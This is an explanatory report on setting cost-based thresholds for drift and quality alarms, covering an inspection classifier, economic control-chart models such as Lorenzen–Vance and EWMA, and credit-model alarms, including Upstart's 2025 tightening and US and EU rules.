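|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the classifier | 100 | 103,000 parts | 3,300 |
| Older classifier | 900 | 930,000 parts | 2,300 |
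| Human review | 3,100 | 3.2 million parts | 4,600 |
| Full stop | 10,100 | 10.4 million parts | 11,800 |

Switching to the older classifier is the cheapest response, even though it makes more mistakes than the main one does under the old lamp. Stopping the line costs 10 per part and prevents harm of only 2 per part, so it doesn't meet the condition that eff · c_out must exceed c_in. If wrong decisions cost ten times as much, human review becomes the cheapest option. Stopping the line makes sense if people can't catch the errors or the engineer can't find the fault while the line is running.

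In the robot experiments, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4 when the same alarms triggered a milder response, a scripted recovery in which the robot paused, backed away and tried again. Even so, in the two main tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening.

Another option is to confirm each alarm with a second check before anyone acts on it. Suppose the inspector normally re-checks 1% of parts. After a first alarm, the inspector re-checks consecutive parts until the results are 19 times as likely under an error rate of 10% as under one of 5%, or the reverse. This takes roughly 130 to 160 parts and wrongly confirms about one false alarm in 20. First alarms can then be false 20 times as often without increasing the number of confirmed false alarms. For a run length of 10,000 re-checked parts, this shortens the delay from 44,600 parts made to about 32,000. Most of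 the gain comes from the extra labels, because spreading the same number of extra re-checks evenly over time would reduce the delay to about 34,000.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, hold back an alarm until the recent data contain at least one outlier. This second check uses the same data and provides no new labels. It can prevent false alarms, but it can also delay correct ones, and in their tests it delayed them somewhat. Its main benefit is giving engineers outliers to examine. When the shift was a handwritten digit the classifier had never seen, that digit often made up 60% or more of the outliers.

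### Alarm fatigue

The rule for γ* can include the cost of engineers ignoring correct alarms after too many false ones. Let F be the number of false alarms per real shift, and suppose engineers act on a correct alarm with probability 1/(1 + kF), where k measures how quickly they lose trust. If they ignore the alarm, the monitor has to detect the shift again, so the average delay becomes (1 + kF) · ln γ/D. Since F is 1/(ργ), the cost per decision is

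(C_F + k · C_D · ln γ / D) / γ + ρ · C_D · ln γ / D

Each false alarm now costs C_F plus a fraction k of the cost of a full detection delay. If k is 1, engineers act on alarms about as often as alarms are correct. With k at 1 and C_F at 100, γ* rises from 103,000 parts to 1.4 million, and the predicted delay grows from 559 parts to 686. Even with k at 0.1, γ* doubles to about 216,000 parts.

Both values of k are guesses. Singh's simulation with census records shows how quickly false alarms can build up, but not how engineers react to them. Teinemaa and colleagues assume that every alarm leads to an intervention, and they name staff workload as an important factor missing from their model. An operator can estimate k by recording which alarms staff investigate and whether that share falls as false alarms accumulate.

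### When the costs are uncertain

All these calculations depend on costs that operators rarely know. Teinemaa and colleagues leave open whether companies can state these costs in a simple way. The rate of shifts is also hard to estimate for a new system that has not yet had a shift.

γ* depends on the two costs only through their ratio, so even a rough range for that ratio rules out many thresholds. If a false alarm on the inspection line costs between 100 and 10,000, γ* lies between 103,000 and 10.3 million parts, and no run length outside that range is optimal. With a run length of about 2.2 million parts, the operator pays at most 17% more than the minimum for any false-alarm cost between 100 and 10,000.

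A run length that is too long is also safer than one that is too short. If a false alarm costs 100, a run length ten times too long raises the total cost by 11%, while one ten times too short raises it by 53%. This applies to shifts of the planned size, but a long run length delays the detection of smaller shifts much more.

A conclusion can hold over a wide range of assumed costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the cost of the robot's time tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 resets per typical successful attempt. At every value they tried, using the first robot's monitor cost more than never intervening, by 0.087 to 0.055 resets per task.

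An operator who knows only a range for the costs can sometimes still choose between the two batch thresholds on the inspection line. Over 100,000 parts, a threshold of 8 errors per batch produces about 128 false alarms, and a threshold of 12 produces about 4. The lower threshold detects a lamp failure about 213 parts sooner, which saves 426 if C_D is 2, so it is the better choice only if a false alarm costs less than about 3.40. An operator who knows that a false alarm costs at least 10 can choose the threshold of 12 without a more exact figure.

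## Stopping a production line

A full stop of the inspection line costs 10,100 at the last section's figures, with 100 for the engineer and 10 for each of the 1,000 parts not made during the search. If the line also has to scrap the first 100 parts after restarting, at 10 each, a false stop costs 11,100. Most of that is lost output, which is a full loss only if the factory can't make the parts later. A factory that can make them at weekends, when the line is normally idle, may lose little more than overtime pay.

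### False stops and late alarms in factories

*Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model* (Simpson and Keats, 1994) adapts a published example about metal castings. In the example, a false alarm costs $975 and leads to a search of about 20 minutes. Poor quality costs $115 an hour when the process is in order and $950 an hour after a fault. *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts* (Murthy and Rambabu, 1997) studies a foundry that cast plates for telephone poles. A false alarm cost Rs 500 and an undetected fault cost Rs 361 an hour, though Murthy and Rambabu assumed some inputs instead of measuring them.

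In both cases, a false alarm costs about as much as 70 to 85 minutes of undetected fault. On the inspection line, which makes a part every ten seconds, a false stop costs as much as 15 hours of undetected lamp failure, mainly because the search takes almost three hours.

The cost of a late alarm depends on which mistakes the shift adds. Suppose a rejected good part costs 10 and a defective part that reaches a customer costs 160. The earlier figure of 40 per extra wrong decision is then the average for a lamp failure that adds four needless rejections for every missed defect. Under the rule for γ*, false alarms should be a quarter as frequent if the failure adds only needless rejections, and four times as frequent if it adds only missed defects.

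A false-alarm rate that looks small can stop a production line very often. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, calculates this for detectors that decide once every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A per-check false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% gives about 29. If each of the three alarms at the lower rate stopped the inspection line for a full search, the line would be stopped for eight hours for every 24 hours it ran. Limiting false stops to one per 30 days of running would require a per-check rate of about 0.001%.

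### Duncan's production cycle

Duncan proposed the first full method for setting a control chart by cost in 1956. A control chart is a plot of measurements from regular samples, with limits that trigger an alarm. The operator chooses three numbers:

- the sample size, n
- the interval between samples, h hours
- the control limit, k, which is how many standard errors the sample average may lie from its target before engineers search for a fault

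The method follows one production cycle, from a process in good order to the end of the next repair. Suppose faults arrive at random, at a rate of ρ per hour. The good period then lasts 1/ρ hours on average and contains about 1/(ρh) samples. If each has a chance α of a false alarm, and a false alarm costs C_F, false alarms cost about

C_F · α / (ρh) per cycle

When a fault does occur, it falls on average about halfway between two samples. Each later sample has a chance p of raising the alarm, so the fault runs undetected for about

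h/p − h/2 hours

Multiplying this by the extra cost per hour gives the cost of delay. Each sample of n parts adds a third cost, a + bn, where a is a fixed charge and b is the cost of measuring one part.

A wider limit lowers both α and p, so false alarms become rarer and delays longer. A longer interval between samples has much the same effect and reduces sampling costs. A larger sample makes a fault easier to detect at the same α, but costs more. Zou (2000), in *An economic Shewhart control chart adjustment strategy for the twenty-first century*, calculated the total cost for a range of limits and found a U-shaped curve, with false alarms accounting for most of the cost at narrow limits and faulty output for most of it at wide limits.

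Duncan assumed that production continues during the search for the cause of an alarm and did not count repairs as a cost of using the control chart. The first assumption rules out stopping the line, the response that makes false alarms most expensive.

### The Lorenzen–Vance formula

Thomas Lorenzen and Lonnie Vance generalised the method in 1986, so that production may either continue or stop. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, set out the formula in full. In slightly different notation, the cost per hour is

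[Q₀/ρ + Q₁·B + C_F·α·s + C_R + (a + bn)/h · (1/ρ + B)] / [1/ρ + (1 − u₁)·α·s·t₀ + V]

with

B = h/p − τ + n·g + u₁·t₁ + u₂·t₂

V = h/p − τ + n·g + t₁ + t₂

The top line is the cost of a cycle and the bottom line is its length. B is the number of hours the line produces with the fault, and V is the whole time from the fault to the end of the repair. The other symbols are:

- Q₀ and Q₁, the hourly cost of poor quality before and after the fault
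- s, the average number of samples in the good period, equal to 1/(e^(ρh) − 1)
- τ, the average time from the last sample to the fault, just under h/2
- g, the time needed to measure one part
- t₀, t₁ and t₂, the time spent searching after a false alarm, finding a real fault and repairing it
- C_R, the cost of finding and repairing a real fault
- u₁, which is 1 if production continues during a search and 0 if it stops, and u₂, which does the same for repairs

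If production continues during the search, a real fault keeps spoiling parts for another t₁ hours. Stopping production at the alarm prevents this, but C_F and C_R must then include the cost of the lost output. The formula has no separate term for that cost, so an operator who leaves it out will calculate that stopping costs almost nothing.

### One example at three false-alarm costs

Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi test the formula on an example. A fault occurs every 100 hours on average and moves the measured quantity by two standard deviations. Poor quality costs 10 an hour before the fault and 100 after it. A sample costs 0.5 plus 0.1 per part, and each part takes three minutes to measure. A false alarm costs 50. Finding and repairing a real fault costs 25 and takes four hours, while the line is stopped.

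The chart uses measurements of one part every 1.5 hours and a limit of 3.24 standard errors. Its cost is 20.47 an hour according to the formula and 20.54 in a simulation of 100,000 cycles. In each cycle, false alarms cost about 4 and faulty production about 1,330, so this chart is far too insensitive.

The next table shows roughly the cheapest design for three false-alarm costs, with all the other inputs unchanged.

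| Cost of a false alarm | Parts per sample | Interval | Limit | Good hours per false alarm | Hours from fault to alarm | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1.45 hours | 3.1 | 750 | 1.1 | 11.54 |
| 500 | 6 | 1.47 hours | 3.7 | 6,800 | 1.2 | 11.70 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 1.62 hours | 4.3 | 95,000 | 1.4 | 11.85 |

When a false alarm costs 100 times as much, the chart with the lowest total cost raises false alarms about 126 times less often but detects the fault only about 15 minutes later. The total cost rises by less than 3%. Most of that total is the 10 an hour that the factory pays even when nothing is wrong, and the rest rises by about a fifth.

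Making false alarms rarer costs this little because the fault is large and measuring more parts is cheap. In Murthy and Rambabu's foundry model, by contrast, a higher false-alarm cost lengthened the interval between samples but left the sample size and control limit unchanged. The difference probably arises because their chart counted defective castings, so its limit could move only by whole castings.

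In the example, stopping the line during the four hours of search and repair lowers the cost of the first design in the table from 15.4 to 11.5 an hour. But the total charge for those four hours is only 25, which assumes that lost output costs nearly nothing. If an idle hour cost more than about 100, keeping the line running after a real alarm would be cheaper.

### When the cheapest design searches too often

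William Woodall argued in 1986 that chart designs chosen only by cost can permit too many false alarms. Simpson and Keats summarise his objections. Engineers who respond to false alarms may make a process more variable by adjusting it when nothing was wrong. Such charts can also be insensitive to small shifts, and accepting some defects because they cost little contradicts the quality philosophy of W. Edwards Deming, who wanted processes kept as close to target as possible.

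In the foundry, an extreme case, Murthy and Rambabu's best plan was to test 28 castings every 1.33 hours, with a limit of 2.14 standard deviations. They put its cost at Rs 175 an hour, compared with Rs 204 for a conventional plan of 30 castings an hour and a limit of three standard deviations. But by their formula, a plan with no chart, in which engineers search for a fault every ten hours, costs only about Rs 118 an hour.

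Searching without sampling is cheaper because the samples provide little evidence for their price. The fault raises the share of defective castings from 5.85% to 9.06%, which is hard to detect in 28 castings. Each sample costs Rs 66, while a search costs Rs 500 and, by assumption, always finds the fault. About 72% of the scheduled searches would find nothing. The model includes the direct cost of these searches but not needless adjustments or the possibility that alarm fatigue would make engineers search less carefully.

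In 1989, Erwin Saniga proposed adding statistical constraints to the cost model. The operator sets a minimum average run length, or a maximum delay for a shift of a given size, and then looks for the cheapest design that meets these limits. This lets a factory rule out a plan with frequent false alarms even if it can't put a price on lost trust.

Simpson and Keats object that people often choose such limits arbitrarily, without knowing what they cost. They prefer to find the cheapest design first, then examine slightly more expensive ones. In an example about the thickness of soft drink bottles, the cheapest chart for detecting a small shift raised a false alarm every 16.7 samples on average. A design that cost 0.9% more increased that interval to 33.9 samples, but the average wait for a correct alarm grew from 6.0 to 7.8 samples. Strict limits on delay can be far more expensive. In the castings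 example with a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, requiring detection in fewer than four samples on average raised the cost by about 30%.

The two approaches work well together. A factory that can't handle more than one false stop a month should impose that limit, but also check how much money a slightly looser or tighter limit would save. Simpson and Keats applied the Lorenzen–Vance formula to CUSUM charts, so their percentages are less certain than their general point.

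### The error for charts with memory

Lorenzen and Vance presented their formula as valid for every kind of chart. To apply it to a CUSUM, the user replaces 1/α with the average number of samples before a false alarm, and 1/p with the average number between a fault and the alarm. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi show that this substitution fails for charts with memory, which carry over evidence from earlier samples.

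They demonstrate the error on the *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) chart, which gives the newest sample a weight r and the previous average a weight 1 − r. With r = 1 the average depends only on the newest sample, and with a small r it depends on many samples.

People usually calculate the average wait for an alarm from a freshly reset chart, but most faults arrive after the chart has been running for a while. The EWMA in these tests has narrow limits just after a reset, so it detects an early fault quickly. In one example with r = 0.05, the average wait grows with the time between the reset and the fault, and levels off at 5.69 samples. The formula applies the short early wait to every fault, so it understates the cost. It also assumes false alarms are spread evenly over the period before the fault, which isn't true of a chart with memory.

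An ordinary CUSUM is slowest to detect a fault right after a reset, so the first error should instead overstate its delay for later faults.

In the example with a false-alarm cost of 50, an EWMA with r = 0.05 actually cost 17.07 an hour, and the formula's estimate was off by 19.4%. With r = 0.2, the cost was 14.76 and the error 6.5%. For a chart without memory, the formula and the simulation agreed to within 0.3%. Across 36 test cases, choosing r by the formula instead of by simulation raised the chart's running cost by between 0.2% and 45.6%.

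Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi correct the formula by averaging the wait over all the times at which a fault could arrive and by using the true average number of false alarms. Calculating these averages is slow, so they recommend simulating whole production cycles instead, and find that 10,000 cycles are enough. Zempléni, Véber and colleagues (2004), in *Control charts*, had avoided the error another way, by using a Markov chain to track the chart's accumulated evidence from one sample to the next. In their calculations, the best CUSUM cost 5% to 25% less than the best chart without memory, so charts with memory are worth the extra work of calculating their costs correctly. The savings were largest when faults were rare and false alarms expensive.

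No one seems to have published a reply to the critique, and some researchers still use the old formula. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024) apply the formula to a CUSUM in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* and don't cite the critique.

### Applying the model to the inspection classifier

The batch rule on the inspection line is a control chart without memory, so the Lorenzen–Vance formula applies to it. The rule counts classifier errors in a batch of re-checked parts. Suppose each re-check costs 3, the earlier price of human review, and a lamp still fails once per 100,000 parts, or about every 278 hours.

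If an alarm stops the line and a false stop costs 11,100, the cheapest plan with batches of 100 is to re-check one batch about every 13 hours and raise an alarm at 10 or more errors. This gives about 0.6 false stops per lamp failure. The rule for γ* gave only about 0.01 at a similar false-alarm cost because it assumed that labels were free and every part was labelled. When labels cost money, the operator buys fewer and has to accept more false alarms and longer delays.

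If the line keeps running and a false alarm costs only the engineer's fee of 100, the result resembles the foundry's. The cheapest plan is to have the engineer inspect the lamp and camera about every nine hours, without re-checking any parts. This costs about half as much as the best plan with batches of 100. However, it works only for faults an engineer can see, and a classifier can fail without any visible fault in the equipment.

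Several assumptions of the factory model do not carry over to a classifier:

- **The fault spoils the parts.** A failed lamp leaves the parts as good as before and spoils only the decisions about them. Stopping the line therefore halts sound production. The factory can instead hold back finished parts and inspect them again, which keeps the cost of delay low until the parts leave the building. After that, missed defects become much more expensive.
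- **A search reveals whether the alarm was true.** If a new batch of steel has a shinier surface, every lamp and camera may be working while the classifier gets worse. Engineers who look only for broken equipment would record a correct alarm as false.
- **Repair restores the old process.** Replacing a lamp does this quickly. If the classifier needs new training data, repair may take days, and the factory needs another way to inspect parts in the meantime.
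- **Faults arrive at a constant rate.** This is plausible for a lamp that fails at random, but dust on a lens builds up gradually, much like the wear in the ship's turbine that Timans and colleagues monitored. New products arrive on dates that the factory knows in advance, so it can schedule extra re-checks.

The size of the shift also varies. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* (1975) extends the cost model to several possible faulty states, each of which could represent a different error rate. Murthy and Rambabu report that earlier researchers found that a single fault of average size was a close approximation. But in *Realistic economic design of Shewhart control charts*, Shiravani, Bameni Moghadam and Pourtaheri (2025) argue that older models substantially understate costs by assuming that no second fault arrives before engineers detect the first. On the inspection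 line, a dirty lens and a failing lamp could easily occur together, and an engineer who replaced only the lamp might restart the line with the classifier still making too many mistakes.

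## Tightening or halting credit decisions

A lender that needlessly refuses a loan usually never learns that the applicant would have repaid it, unlike a factory, which can re-inspect its parts after a needless stoppage and find that they were sound.

Lenders deal with two kinds of alarm. An *applicant alarm* flags one application as too risky or too unusual, and the lender refuses the application or sends it for manual review. A *model alarm* concerns the model that scores every application, and the lender may respond by tightening its criteria, falling back on another model or stopping automated approval. A needless model alarm can lose the lender hundreds of loans a week, compared with one loan for a needless applicant alarm.

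### The break-even for one applicant

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 800 and a default loses it 5,000. If an applicant will default with probability p, the loan earns on average

(1 − p) · 800 − p · 5,000

This is zero at p = 800/5,800, or about 13.8%, so refusal pays only above that probability. Teinemaa and colleagues' condition for worthwhile alarms gives the same figure if the lost 800 is the only cost of a refusal.

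Of every 100 people refused at the break-even default probability of 13.8%, about 86 would have repaid. Those 86 refusals are all false alarms if the alarm is meant to detect actual defaults, but none of them is if it is meant to detect a default probability above 13.8% and the scores are right. The lender accepts these refusals because one default loses as much as 6.25 repaid loans earn.

Most borrowers have a default probability well below the break-even of 13.8%. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports that probabilities between 1% and 10% are common, depending on the product. At 5%, a loan earns 510 on average, which the lender forgoes if a faulty score above 13.8% leads it to reject the applicant.

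Manual review is a middle option between automatic approval and automatic refusal. Suppose a review costs 60, catches 40% of future defaulters and wrongly refuses 10% of people who would repay. Review is then better than automatic approval when the default probability is above 6.7%, and better than automatic refusal up to 17.7%. Review also makes sense for outliers, because a score of 4% is weak evidence of low risk when the model has seen few similar applicants.

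### A needless week and an undetected month

For a model alarm, the lender has to compare the margin it loses through needless refusals with the losses from a shift it has not noticed. The comparison needs several assumptions:

- The lender grants 1,000 loans a month, or about 231 a week.
- Normally 5% of them default, so the average loan earns 510.
- A shift raises the default rate to 20% in one recognisable fifth of the loans and leaves the rest at 5%.
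- Applicants whom the lender refuses do not come back.
- A false alarm lasts a week, and a correct one shortens the undetected period by a month.

The shift raises the overall default rate to 8% and costs the lender 174,000 a month. The lender can't recover all of that after an alarm, and how much it recovers depends on how it responds. In the table, the older scorecard approves as many loans as the main model, and 6% of the loans it approves default with or without the shift. The reviewers perform as in the previous example.

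| Response to the alarm | Cost of a needless week | Gain from acting a month earlier | Share of alarms that must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 118,000 | a loss of 336,000 | never pays |
| Refuse the affected fifth | 24,000 | 72,000 | 25% |
| Use the older scorecard | 13,000 | 116,000 | 10% |
| Review the affected fifth by hand | 1,700 | 55,000 | 3% |

Halting all lending is a bad response here even when the alarm is correct, because most of the loans are still profitable. Halting saves money only if the loans would default at an average rate above 13.8%. If the shift had raised the default rate to 20% everywhere, each month of lending would lose 360,000, and a needless week without lending would cost about as much as ten days of lending under an undetected shift.

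The older scorecard does best in this example only because the shift leaves it unharmed. A recession would probably damage both models.

### Late defaults and hidden repayments

Defaults take longer than a week or a month to observe. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the usual definition of default as three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. With monthly payments, no borrower can meet that definition in the first two months, and the lender can't compare predictions with complete outcomes until the year is over.

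Even then, a small group of loans provides weak evidence. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, so about five should default. If the lender raises an alarm at ten or more defaults, and defaults are independent, the false-alarm rate is 2.8%. But if the true default rate has risen to 8%, the chance of an alarm is only 28%. In practice, a recession hits many borrowers at once, so defaults are not independent and their number varies more than in this calculation.

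A false alarm that leads to refusals is also hard to correct, because the refused applicants produce no repayments that could show the alarm was wrong. If the lender refuses the affected fifth of applicants because of a false alarm, it forgoes a margin of 102,000 a month, but its books show no loss. Loans it granted to similar people before the alarm still produce outcomes, but those outcomes can't show whether applicants have changed since.

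The lender can get the missing evidence by approving a few of these applicants at random. If the true default rate is 5%, about 30 loans are enough, on average, for the evidence to favor that rate over 20% by 19 to 1. If the alarm was correct, those loans lose about 11,000 in total, roughly a tenth of the monthly margin at stake. The outcomes take months to arrive, so it is best to start on the day of the alarm.

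### Monitoring payments before the labels arrive

Some lenders monitor their models' inputs while they wait to learn whether customers pay. *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, by Baier and Dragiev, describes a monitor for an online payment provider. The provider has to decide within a few hundred milliseconds whether a shopper may pay after delivery, but it may wait weeks to learn whether the customer paid. The paper draws on almost ten years of running such systems, and Dragiev works at Zalando Payments.

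At regular intervals, the monitor takes the last n requests and compares the distribution of each input feature with its distribution in the training data. It measures the difference with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance for any feature exceeds a threshold, an operator investigates.

Baier and Dragiev tested window sizes on an artificial feature, such as the value of a shopping basket, whose mean fell from 100 to 90. Windows of 10 requests gave large distances even before the change, which would cause false alarms. Windows of 1,000 gave small distances before the change but reacted late. The distance grows in proportion to the share of new requests in the window, so a window of 1,000 needs about 200 requests after the change to reach a threshold of 2, and a window of 100 needs about 20. Baier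 and Dragiev recommend the smallest window that keeps the distance low when nothing has changed.

The number of payments per hour rises and falls every day, so a comparison with the whole training set shows a large difference at certain hours and can cause false alarms. When Baier and Dragiev compared each period only with training data from the same time of day, the measured distance stayed low.

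The paper suggests starting with a low threshold and raising it slightly whenever alarms are clearly false. This works for faults that an engineer can check at once, such as a system that sends amounts in cents instead of euros. It works less well for real changes in customers, because nobody can tell for weeks whether such a change has made the predictions worse. An operator who only raises the threshold also gets no warning when it is too high. The paper reports no false-alarm rates or delays from the live system.

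### How banks use the population stability index

Banks mostly rely on the population stability index, with cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 from Lewis's 1994 book. A value between the two means the bank should investigate further. False alarms affect banks with small portfolios most. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers with no shift, spread over ten equally common risk grades, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% for five grades. They cite the reports of three South African banking groups as evidence that portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers are common.

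In Potgieter and colleagues' alternative test, the lender chooses d, the largest change it will tolerate in any grade's share of borrowers. They show that the portfolio's default rate can then change by at most d times the sum of the grades' default probabilities. If ten grades have default probabilities of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and d is 2 percentage points, this limit is 1.1 points. The largest possible change is smaller, 0.5 points, because some grades' shares can rise only if others fall. If each additional default costs 5,800, the added cost is at most 29 per loan, which the lender can use to judge whether d is reasonable.

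This limit depends on default probabilities within each grade staying the same. In the example with the affected fifth, some applicants default more often but the mix of applicants doesn't change, so the index stays near zero while the lender loses 174,000 a month.

The opposite error also occurs. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry and looks riskier, so the scorecard raises false alarms about applicants even though nobody has become more likely to default. A stability index can't distinguish this from a real change in customers, so someone has to investigate before the lender using the scorecard tightens its criteria.

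### The pandemic and its reversal

The COVID-19 pandemic changed both borrowers and the economy within weeks. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) surveyed UK banks about the pandemic's effects. The survey was sent to 26 banks with about 90% of the sector's assets, according to the think tank Bruegel. Finadium's *BoE research shows COVID-19 boosted machine learning and data science* reports that about 35% of banks said their machine-learning models performed worse. That is at most about nine banks, and the figure covers all uses of machine learning, not only credit. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concludes that banks need more continuous monitoring than static testing provides.

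Upstart is an American company whose model scores personal loans for banks and investors. Its chief executive, Girouard (2022), reports in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* that government payments to households in 2020 greatly reduced defaults on most kinds of loan, and that the end of those payments in late 2021 greatly increased them. A model trained before the pandemic would therefore have predicted too many defaults at first. A lender that waited a year for the outcomes of its 2020 loans and then retrained on them would have got a model that predicted too few, just as defaults rose.

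Girouard reports that investors who bought the riskier loans could expect 12 quarterly batches to beat their target returns and five to fall short. Banks, which kept the safer loans, could expect every batch from 2018 to 2021 to meet or exceed its target. These are Upstart's own forecasts, published to reassure investors. Some lenders and investors still paused or reduced their lending in 2022, and Upstart expected its revenue to fall by 25% in one quarter. Girouard attributes this to fear of losses, not to a fault in the model. If that is right, part of the pullback was a false alarm by lenders and investors about the model.

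### A model that overreacted

A needless tightening reduced Upstart's lending and revenue in the summer of 2025. Its model detected signs of economic stress, approved fewer applicants and raised interest rates, but in Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), managers describe the signals as temporary and see no material worsening in borrowers' credit. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter, and fee revenue was roughly $16 million, or about 6%, below plan. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the company made $2.9 billion of loans where analysts had expected $3.3 billion, and that its shares fell by 14.8%.

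Upstart (2025) reports 428,056 loans in that quarter. If the same share of applications had become loans as in the previous quarter, there would have been about 69,000 more. This is a rough estimate, because applications had risen by over 30% and the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. The 69,000 also includes people who turned down a more expensive loan.

The company's technology chief attributed the tightening partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and "sampling variance", which means some of the reaction was to noise. The company had since changed its calibration method and expected this to halve the unwanted monthly swings in its conversion rate.

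Girouard argued on the call that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, because this one had reverted. That holds for a single applicant near break-even, where a default costs far more than a lost loan, but it may not hold for the whole stream of applicants, most of whom are profitable, as the needless week showed. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports a proposed class action in which shareholders take the opposite view, alleging that the company had calibrated the model too conservatively.

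### What the rules require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If errors persist beyond the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors.

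The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It gives no figure for false alarms or detection delay. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three regulators, also withdraws 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announces a request for information on banks' use of AI.

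The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them how to obtain them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that internal policy required the refusal. A lender that tightens its criteria after a model alarm therefore needs a specific reason for each person it refuses. Neither the Act nor the regulation gives applicants a general right to have a human review the decision.

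The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, explicitly applied this duty to complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation but not the duty. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists the changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and the notice of reasons is not among them. One of the changes is that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate-impact claims, which allege that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. This affects model alarms because a needless tightening that falls mostly on one such group is now harder to challenge under that regulation.

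The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but its duties for them do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) puts the new date for stand-alone systems at 2 December 2027. From then on, the company that supplies a credit-scoring system must design it so that people can oversee it and must monitor it after sale. The lender must monitor its operation and assign competent staff to oversee it. A person significantly harmed by the system's output can ask for an explanation of the part it played. EU data-protection law already lets people demand human intervention in many fully automated decisions.

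None of these rules sets a tolerable false-alarm rate. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number, and the American guidance lets each bank set its own thresholds.

### The cost to people wrongly refused

The break-even of 13.8% includes only the lender's gains and losses. A refused applicant may have to borrow at a higher rate elsewhere, or do without a car needed for work. Suppose the loan is worth 600 to a borrower who repays it. Including that benefit raises the break-even to 1,400/6,400, or 21.9%.

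Borrowers who default are also worse off, with debts and a damaged credit record. If a default costs the borrower 2,000, the break-even falls to 1,400/8,400, or 16.7%. An applicant with a 15% chance of default would still be worth approving, although the lender would lose money on average.

The omission matters more for model alarms. In the needless week without lending, about 219 people who would have repaid lose 600 each, while about 12 others avoid a default that would have cost them 2,000 each. The net harm to applicants is about 108,000, which raises the total from the lender's own 118,000 to 226,000. A lender that counted both would need stronger evidence before it stopped lending.

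The harm can also spread beyond one lender. A refused applicant usually applies elsewhere, which adds another enquiry to the credit file, and extra enquiries would indicate higher risk on a scorecard like the one du Pisanie and colleagues describe. If several lenders react to the same economic signal at once, the applicant may find no other lender, and the assumed loss of 600 would be far too low.

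A lender can estimate part of this cost by asking refused applicants what they did next or, where the law allows, by checking credit records to see whether they borrowed elsewhere and repaid. These records are biased towards people whom another lender accepted, but checking them is one of the few ways to discover that an alarm was false without granting the loans.
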